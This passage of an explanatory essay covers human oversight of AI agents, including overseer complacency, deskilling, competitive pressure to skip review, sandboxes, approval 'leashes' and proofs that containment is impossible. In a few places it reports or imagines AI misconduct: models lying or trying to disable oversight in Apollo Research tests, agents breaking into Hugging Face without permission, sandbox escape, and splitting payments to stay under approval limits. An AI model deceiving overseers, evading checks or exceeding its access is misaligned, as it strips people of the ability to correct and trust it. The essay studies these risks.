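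Responsibility is harder to divide when the overseer was also careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so she had more control than Elish's term implies. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, and federal investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly.

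The same reasoning applies to office work. If a company expects a clerk to approve 400 payments an hour, the clerk has nine seconds for each. The company has already decided that most will go unexamined, so it would be unfair to blame the clerk when a fraudulent one gets through.

### How to make overseers more effective

Many of these failures come from how organisations arrange oversight, so organisations can fix some of them. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so it should also report when it makes unusual corrections. If the invoice agent keeps guessing at missing order numbers, for instance, the screen should show that it guessed. Bainbridge also thought that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by a method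 that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The company then saves less than it hoped.

Designers often add explanations to such screens, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons in their analysis do not establish causes, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

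Selective escalation, sending people only the cases that need them, has somewhat better support. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These combinations did better than either people or AI alone (g = 0.22), but with only four comparisons the result could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues think many decision tasks would have gone better if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at.

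Escalation works only if the system can tell which cases are doubtful, and current agents' confidence is often a poor guide to that. Escalation also recreates the situation Bainbridge described, because the overseer sees only rare, difficult cases. A company could reduce this problem by sending its clerks some ordinary invoices too, so that they stay in practice and remember what a normal invoice looks like.

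Overseers also need real authority to refuse. A clerk who has to justify every rejected payment to a manager, but never has to justify an approval, will learn to approve. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have authority, but this kind of pressure is hard to detect. A refusal rate of zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that the clerk is rubber-stamping.

Planted errors can distinguish the two. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners immediately whether they found them. A company could add false invoices to the clerk's list in the same way and block payment of any that the clerk approved. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling the clerk promptly which errors were planted might avoid this, and the exercise would also give the clerk practice.

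Bainbridge also suggested that operators control the system manually for part of each shift or, failing that, practise regularly on a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she thought operators should learn general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular faults. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work. The Pakistani doctors' results suggest that a general course on AI is no substitute for practice in catching errors.

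### Where the next overseers would come from

Training today's overseers better does not guarantee that there will be enough overseers in twenty years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, treats experienced people's time as the scarce input for checking AI and describes two ways the supply of these people could shrink.

They call the first of these the "missing junior loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, such as drafting simple contracts or fixing small bugs. If agents do that work more cheaply, companies stop giving it to juniors, and fewer people gain the experience to check agents later. In the model, the stock of experience, S, changes over time as follows:

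change in S = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S

T_e is time spent in education, T_m is time spent on routine, measurable work, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice. The number σ, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the simulation resembles real work. γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which experience is lost or becomes outdated.

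If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 1/2), cutting juniors' routine work from 40 hours a week to 10 while their education stays the same eventually halves the stock of experience. Thirty hours of simulated practice would make up for the lost work if the simulation were as good as real work. If it were half as good, experience would settle about 21 percent below its original level. Catalini, Hui and Wu are optimistic about such practice because AI can generate cases to suit each learner.

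The shortage of experienced overseers would take a long time to appear. If experience declines by 5 percent a year, it takes about 14 years to halve, even when nobody gains new experience. Companies could therefore cut junior hiring for a decade and still find enough experienced people to check their agents. Each company also has little reason to prevent the shortage, since a junior it trains may leave for a competitor.

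The equation probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that people gain no experience from checking AI's work. On that assumption, a junior lawyer who reviews an agent's contracts with a senior colleague would learn nothing about contracts, which seems unlikely. Bainbridge's account of practice suggests that she might learn less than she would by drafting them, but how much less is an empirical question.

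The other threat is the "codifier's curse", in which experts help to replace themselves by recording what they know, as when a lawyer's corrections train the next agent. The model represents this as:

growth of knowledge = δ × (A + P) × R + β × T

A and P are public and private knowledge, R is the time people spend on research, and T is the time experts spend on steering and checking. δ is the productivity of research, and β, the capture rate, is how much of the experts' work the company records. More checking therefore speeds up the growth of the knowledge that makes agents cheaper to use.

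An expert who sees this coming can do little to stop it alone. If one lawyer refuses to record her reasoning, the company can hire another who agrees to, so each lawyer has reason to take the pay while it lasts. Catalini, Hui and Wu compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

But their equation adds the same amount of knowledge for every hour of checking. The thousandth correction of the same mistake adds very little, while new laws, products and frauds keep creating cases that no one has recorded. So the curse should take effect fastest in stable fields with many similar cases.

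The two effects also partly offset each other, because the missing junior loop makes experts scarcer while the codifier's curse makes them less necessary. If agents learned everything the experts know before they retired, the lack of successors would not matter much. The danger is that agents learn enough to replace juniors but not enough to do without experts.

### Are junior jobs disappearing?

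The missing junior loop begins when companies hire fewer young people for work that AI can do. There is good evidence that this has happened in the United States, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

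Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other jobs, up from a 15 percent gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

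Employment of young workers fell mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, a summary of the findings by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), adds that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. This roughly fits the missing junior loop, in which companies would keep the people who can check the work and stop hiring those who would have learned to.

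Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work rather than AI. Remote work can make junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn, and it spread through many of the same occupations as AI. Software developers rank near the top for both, and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

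AI and remote work each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring when they were considered separately. Moving from an occupation with little potential for remote work, like construction carpentry, to one with much more, like financial analysis, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The same step in AI exposure predicted a similar fall. When both were considered together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Companies and regions that had actually offered more remote work also hired fewer juniors later.

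Other evidence also suggests that AI is not the main cause of young workers' difficulties in the job market. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports that the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist at the university, found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

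But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their gap persists when they control for remote work. The two studies also measure different things: one counts young people in jobs, and the other counts the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll data has kept widening since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that remote work would not naturally produce a decline concentrated among the young and in jobs where AI automates tasks. A decline among the young does fit remote work well, because juniors need the most supervision. The concentration in jobs where AI automates tasks is stronger evidence for AI.

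Remote work and AI may also both have contributed to the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that machines could read. A manager who sends a junior written instructions and receives a finished document can easily send the same instructions to an AI. For now, remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but AI may explain part of why it has continued.

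People who never get a junior job don't gain the experience to become overseers, whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler consider their finding hopeful because companies can learn to supervise juniors remotely. They cite research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18 percent more feedback. If AI is the main cause, better management will not be enough, and somebody will have to pay for juniors to practice work that companies no longer need them to do.

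Employment figures are also an incomplete measure of lost practice. An 11 percent fall in young workers still leaves most of them in work, but a junior programmer who has an agent write all her code counts as employed even if she learns little about finding bugs.

### What happened to the endoscopists

Working with AI might also weaken skills that people already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, 1,443 in total.

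The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before they had worked with AI, and in 22.4 percent when they worked without it afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the drop was not due to inexperience.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The centres might have seen healthier patients in the later months, or used AI for the patients they considered more likely to have adenomas. In those months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the patients they examined with AI, also below the original rate. AI assistance usually raises detection, so a change in the patients or in the pace of work seems quite likely. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose so much skill, although they might have lost the habit of searching carefully sooner.

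A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine comparable patients without it. If the loss of skill is real, Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual practice would put some patients at risk, a problem that does not arise in an invoice department. Taken at face value, the detection rates from the later months imply that a doctor who did 100 colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice would find adenomas in about three fewer patients than with AI. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, if the skill carries over to real patients.

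## Will competition push people out of the loop?

Effective oversight costs money, which a competitor may decide not to spend. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in Science in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to use it widely and cut back on expensive human verification, or lose to rivals that do. People would then hand over important roles in society to AI systems, which would not have to plot to get them.

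Faster AI makes human review a larger share of the time a job takes. Suppose an engineering firm takes 100 hours to produce a design, including 10 hours of review by its senior engineers. Cutting the review to 1 hour saves 9 percent of the total time. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.8 hours. The whole job then takes 11.8 hours with the full review and 2.8 hours with the short one, so the same cut saves 76 percent.

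| Speed of the other work | Total with 10 hours of review | Total with 1 hour of review | Time saved by the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100 hours | 91 hours | 9% |
| 10 times faster | 19 hours | 10 hours | 47% |
| 50 times faster | 11.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 76% |
| Instant | 10 hours | 1 hour | 90% |

Cutting review saves the firm nine hours in every row. If its engineers cost $100 an hour, that saves $900 per design. The firm should keep the full review if those nine hours prevent more than $900 in expected losses. Faster AI doesn't change that comparison, but it gives a rival that reviews less a bigger advantage. Before AI, the rival could deliver about 9 percent sooner. With AI, it could deliver in a quarter of the time and, if computing is cheap, charge about a quarter of the price.

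Customers who knew about the difference would still have reason to choose the careful firm, because the extra $900 would buy more than $900 of protection. The dilemma is therefore most serious when customers can't tell which firms check their work, when the losses fall on other people, or when being first matters more than being right. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model predicts unchecked deployment in the first two cases, and the third is common in war.

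### Lee's reply

The journalist Timothy B. Lee calls this dilemma "a failure of imagination" in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. He thinks organisations can get most of the benefits of AI without handing over control, because people already know how to delegate work to others whose goals may differ from their own.

Lee had felt the dilemma himself while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It needed his permission to run commands that might do harm, but he often didn't understand what the commands would do or why they were needed. The permission requests soon annoyed him, and he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He concluded that approving each step is a poor form of oversight and that other forms work better.

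His first alternative is the principle of least privilege, giving a worker access only to what the job requires. Companies find this hard to apply strictly to employees, who do many different tasks in a week. It is easier with agents because a company can create a separate copy for each task and run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment containing only the files it needs. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules work this way. Nobody has to approve the agent's steps, since they affect nothing outside the sandbox. If the result is bad, the user deletes that copy and tries again.

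Good results eventually have to leave the sandbox, and software companies already have procedures for this. They record every change so they can undo it, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review the code, and may release it to 1 percent of users first. They designed these checks to catch human mistakes. Lee expects agents to make the checks stricter by writing more tests and leaving programmers more time for review.

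Organisations make other important decisions in a similar way: they propose a plan, review it and then carry it out. Architects draw blueprints before anyone builds a factory, and medical scientists submit a detailed plan before they begin a trial. Lee expects AI to write many of these proposals and help people evaluate them, but he thinks the people responsible will keep demanding documents they can understand.

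They have time to, he argues, because plans are usually carried out at the speed of the physical world. An agent might draw a perfect blueprint in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build, so a week of review would hardly delay its opening. If the engineering firm were designing a building that took 2,000 hours to put up, cutting nine hours of review would shorten the project by less than half a percent.

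The people who approve important decisions also tend to be cautious. Lee notes that banks and hospitals could already be much more productive with less bureaucracy. They keep it because a bad decision can bring lawsuits, fines and damaged careers, while holding too many meetings doesn't get anyone fired. He thinks AI might push some of these organisations to take slightly more risk, but not to abandon human review.

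Lee also thinks review would remain useful no matter how intelligent the agent became, because good decisions also depend on context and values. A chief executive may look at a blueprint and realise she forgot to mention an important goal. A contractor or local official may know something that nobody told the agent.

Lee applies the same reasoning to AI that deceives people. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that several leading models sometimes lied or tried to disable their oversight when researchers gave them conflicting goals. Lee takes this seriously but considers it a familiar problem, since organisations have long had to guard against managers who pursue their own interests.

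Lee says in the essay that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence or in a sudden leap in one system's abilities. A reader objects in a comment that most of his methods depend on his being right about this. A sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. His comparison with dishonest managers depends on it too, because managers' supervisors are usually about as capable as they are.

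Sandboxes may also fail well before superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission.

Lee's points about physical speed and legal caution depend much less on how capable AI becomes. Concrete takes time to set no matter who designed the building, and patients can sue a hospital whose managers misunderstood an AI's proposal. These points show that people will have the time and motive to review a plan, but not that they will be able to judge it. They also apply poorly to work that never reaches the physical world, such as financial trading and much of software development, where the 76 percent saving is still tempting.

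### Do markets punish poor control?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Lee and expect market forces to favour companies that control AI well, although not those that have people approve its every action. But in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, in industries such as nineteenth-century steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave customers and workers to bear the cost of poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the races ended once regulation made companies bear that cost themselves. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not answer Bengio and colleagues' warning about armed forces.

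Their main modern example is self-driving cars. Writing in April 2025, they compared four companies and found that the safest had been the most successful. Waymo had a strong safety culture and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was about to close. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accused of using customers as test drivers, faced lawsuits and investigations.

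The comparison has held up fairly well since then. Waymo runs a large service in several US cities, and Cruise is gone. Tesla fits less well, because its more aggressive approach has not driven it out of the business. It began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 and was one of the seven developers that Senator Markey questioned in 2026.

This is good evidence that carelessness can ruin a company, but regulators did much of the punishing. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's part "small but helpful", but they also think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo.

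A car crash is also unusually easy to see and to trace to a company. A flawed contract or a security hole may go unnoticed for years, so the market has less chance to punish whoever skipped the check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that social media, where companies' algorithms choose what billions of people see, turned out differently from self-driving cars.

Each of Waymo's remote agents covers dozens of cars, so its success doesn't show that markets reward having many people in the loop. In this industry, the market seems to have rewarded a safe machine and a careful company more than close human supervision.

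### Schulman's leash

John Schulman thinks competition could push people aside even if AI does what its owners intend. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he imagines AI that outperforms people at basically all jobs. Companies run by AI might then make decisions much faster than those run by people. They would also be easier to manage, because AI doesn't need pay or the same kinds of motivation as people. He thinks the same pressure might affect governments and militaries.

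Schulman proposes training sufficiently capable AI systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing an employee. He calls this a leash but admits the word is slightly misleading, because the model itself would enforce the limit.

The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "OK". The AI might first have to teach them the background and then quiz them. For example, suppose the invoice agent proposes replacing the supplier of a third of the company's parts. It would explain the difference in price and the penalty for ending the old contract, then ask the finance director what the company would do if the first delivery came late. If she couldn't answer, the agent would have to explain the problem again before it could act.

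Explaining and approving only the consequential decisions could take less time than approving everything. Approving every invoice took the clerk 50 hours a month. If only ten decisions a month were consequential and each took an hour to explain, informed approval would take ten hours. But "consequential" is hard to define. A series of small decisions can commit a company as firmly as one large one, and an agent that has to ask before spending $5,000 could make several payments of $4,900.

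Schulman thinks the leash is challenging but achievable with current techniques. He says it would already be useful, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or shares a password is harder for criminals to exploit. But he calls the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". People would face a lot of pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. He thinks the most serious problem is that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to forbid AI from doing work it ought to be allowed to do. As an example, he says New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every profession did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

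If AI developers built the leash into their models, a business could not switch it off, but it could move to a rival's model that asked fewer questions. Competitive pressure would then fall mainly on a handful of developers, which governments can regulate more easily than millions of businesses. The leash also relies on the AI being honest, because the same system proposes the action, explains it and writes the quiz. It is therefore better at helping people keep track of an obedient AI than at protecting them from a deceptive one.

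*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a similar test with human examiners. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff would have to explain the design, code and process without AI help, although no single person would need to know everything. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show that they understand it.

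Because auditors would examine only a sample, the audits could take fairly little time. If people understood only three-quarters of a company's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one they did not understand. At 90 minutes each, the audit meetings would take about 26 hours, plus preparation. If people understood all but one project in twenty, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing leading AI developers that requires such evidence of understanding as a condition for continuing.

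### From companies to whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the dilemma to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, and they describe other pressures to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers also pay taxes on human labour and follow rules about wages and safety, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. And if people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes automation more necessary.

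*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, so people can influence businesses through what they buy and by striking. Governments have also relied on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reason to educate people and extend their rights. If a state got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, and AI did most of its work, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if they could still vote.

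Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities failed. AI can produce and spread ideas without human help, so a harmful idea could do more damage before it died out.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none rebelled or deceived anyone. In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, much as labour's share of income tends to zero in Restrepo's model. In the worse version, businesses that serve AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

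This is also a challenge to Lee and to Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on liability and regulation to keep companies careful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence politics and public opinion, weakening the institutions meant to restrain them. California's 2026 laws on AI at work show that a government can still require human review. But unions sponsored several of the bills, and they could lose much of their power if employers no longer need their members' work.

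However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted AI progress. If agents remained too unreliable to run a tax office or a supply chain, governments and companies would still need people.

People can also have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in democracies compete for their votes. Norway was already a democracy when it grew rich from oil, and it has stayed one, although many other oil states have remained autocratic. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' labour. But Norway still needs workers, so it is only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

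### What programmers do when agents ask permission

Programmers have used agents more than most other workers, so their habits are the best available evidence of whether people keep checking what agents do. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve them without checking. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and 62 percent of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

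To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while an automatic AI check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

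In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells a product that is more useful when it runs for longer. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than people who did. Still, the results suggest that people can leave the loop even without pressure from competitors. If a human check catches one in seven dangerous commands and an automatic check catches six in seven, a company has good reason to replace the person even if its competitors keep human checks.

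Competition may add to this. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic mode complete about 25 percent more code changes than others. Some of that difference may be because more productive programmers choose the mode, but a manager comparing two teams might not account for that.

Programmers still pay some attention, however. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run particular commands. This gap fits Lee's expectation that people will review proposals more carefully than individual steps. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. But users can only object to problems they notice, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they catch hidden security holes.

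Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. As they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

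More worryingly, people seem to oversee difficult work less than easy work. In agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of actions on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks. Complex tasks involve more steps, which makes approving each step more tedious, but their mistakes may also be harder to find.

### A company that doubled its output

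The best evidence on what happens inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month.

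Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they adopted AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month, they estimated an increase of about 46 percent. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

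Human review did not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

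The number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled, while the number that no other person had looked at rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people reviewed about 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, that 100 had grown to 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed. Much of the additional review was superficial. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

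He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the skipped reviews may have been of little use, in which case dropping them was sensible. But these measures can miss security holes and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, which a company might discover only years later.

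The study doesn't show that competitors forced the company to cut back on review. The company's own target counted completed changes and gave no credit for careful checking. The study also doesn't compare the company with a rival that kept reviewing everything, so it doesn't show whether such a rival would have lost customers. He and colleagues warn that the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its use, so other companies may change more slowly.

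People also skip review where commercial pressure is much weaker. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers and sell nothing, most changes that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Convenience alone may explain this. If so, laws that protect careful companies from being undercut would solve only part of the problem.

Competition is probably strongest among the companies that develop the most capable AI. They can still slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026, but staff at these companies describe losing touch with the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". By August 2026, Anthropic rated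 Claude as leading 26 percent of its research and development work. Under its definition, a person supervises that work and approves the results but doesn't have to understand them.

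## Can people control a system more capable than they are?

People often control others who know more than they do. A hospital manager can suspend a surgeon without knowing how to operate, and a finance director can overrule a tax lawyer. Pessimists about AI think this kind of control stops working once the gap in speed or ability is large enough, and a few claim to have proved it.

### Machines too fast to correct

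Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, raised this problem in the journal Science in 1960. He argued that a machine could go beyond what its designer understood, which many people then thought impossible. His example was a draughts program that had learned to beat its designer, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. Wiener warned that people might eventually work out why such a machine acted as it did, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless.

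Norbert Wiener concluded that if people can't step in once a machine has started, they must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". An AI agent told to pay every invoice on time, for example, could follow that instruction and empty the company's account overnight by paying thousands of fake invoices.

Samuel replied in Science later that year that machines have no will and only carry out their programmers' intentions. That reasonably answers fears of rebellion, but Wiener's problem arises even with a machine that follows its instructions. A better answer is that people can set automatic stops in advance. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, US regulators brought in new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too quickly. Such stops don't require anyone to react in milliseconds, but someone does have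 to foresee the danger.

*Control Inversion*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who build them instead of giving them more. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He compares people in charge of superintelligence to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. One of her working days lasts ten weeks for the company, and if she takes a week off, she misses about a year. Her information is out of date before she finishes reading it. Even loyal staff would have to make decisions without her, or the company would fail.

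Aguirre's executive may not lose control through slowness alone, however. A board of directors that meets six days a year is nearly as slow, since it is present for about one working day in 42. Boards still appoint and dismiss managers and approve the largest deals. People could similarly leave quick decisions to AI and keep the strategic ones. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee expects generals to do this.

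But directors are roughly as capable as the managers they supervise, and they can call on auditors and courts. Aguirre thinks that differences in complexity and depth of thought, together with speed, would make control impossible or meaningless even if the AI were perfectly aligned, meaning it wanted what people want. The analogy is therefore most persuasive if the executive also can't follow what her staff are doing, so that she could still say yes or no but would have little idea what she was choosing.

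### Yampolskiy's dilemma

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI and that people can at best make it safer, but not completely safe. He notes that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. He found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI is solvable.

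Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. He concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, because they must either stay in charge and risk foolish or malicious orders, or let AI decide and lose control.

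The car example shows a real trade-off, but a passenger who chose implicit control would get most of the safety and keep most of the control. Yampolskiy rejects such compromises because he thinks partial safety doesn't exist where human survival is at stake. By that standard, nobody can control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor either. Superintelligence might call for a stricter standard because it might leave no second chance, but a one-in-a-million risk of disaster would still be far better than a one-in-ten risk.

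Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a way to control it would also work in easier cases. But even if people could never control such a system, they might still control an AI that designs drugs or manages a warehouse. Yampolskiy says that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, so the dispute is about where control fails between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

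### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) proves that no test can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Containment, which the paper defines as a procedure that stops a program whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it run, requires such a test.

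The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many cases are easy, but some are extremely hard. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists and still have no answer, so nobody knows whether the program would stop.

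Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If someone had such a method, a programmer could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted, so the method would be wrong about that program.

Now suppose that a company has a perfect harm test for its invoice agents. Somebody takes any program, T, with any input, I, and builds an agent with two instructions:

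1. Run T on I.
2. Send all the company's money to a fraudster.

Running T harms nobody by itself, and the agent reaches the second instruction only if T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues call this kind of program HaltHarm and the test Harm, so that:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I

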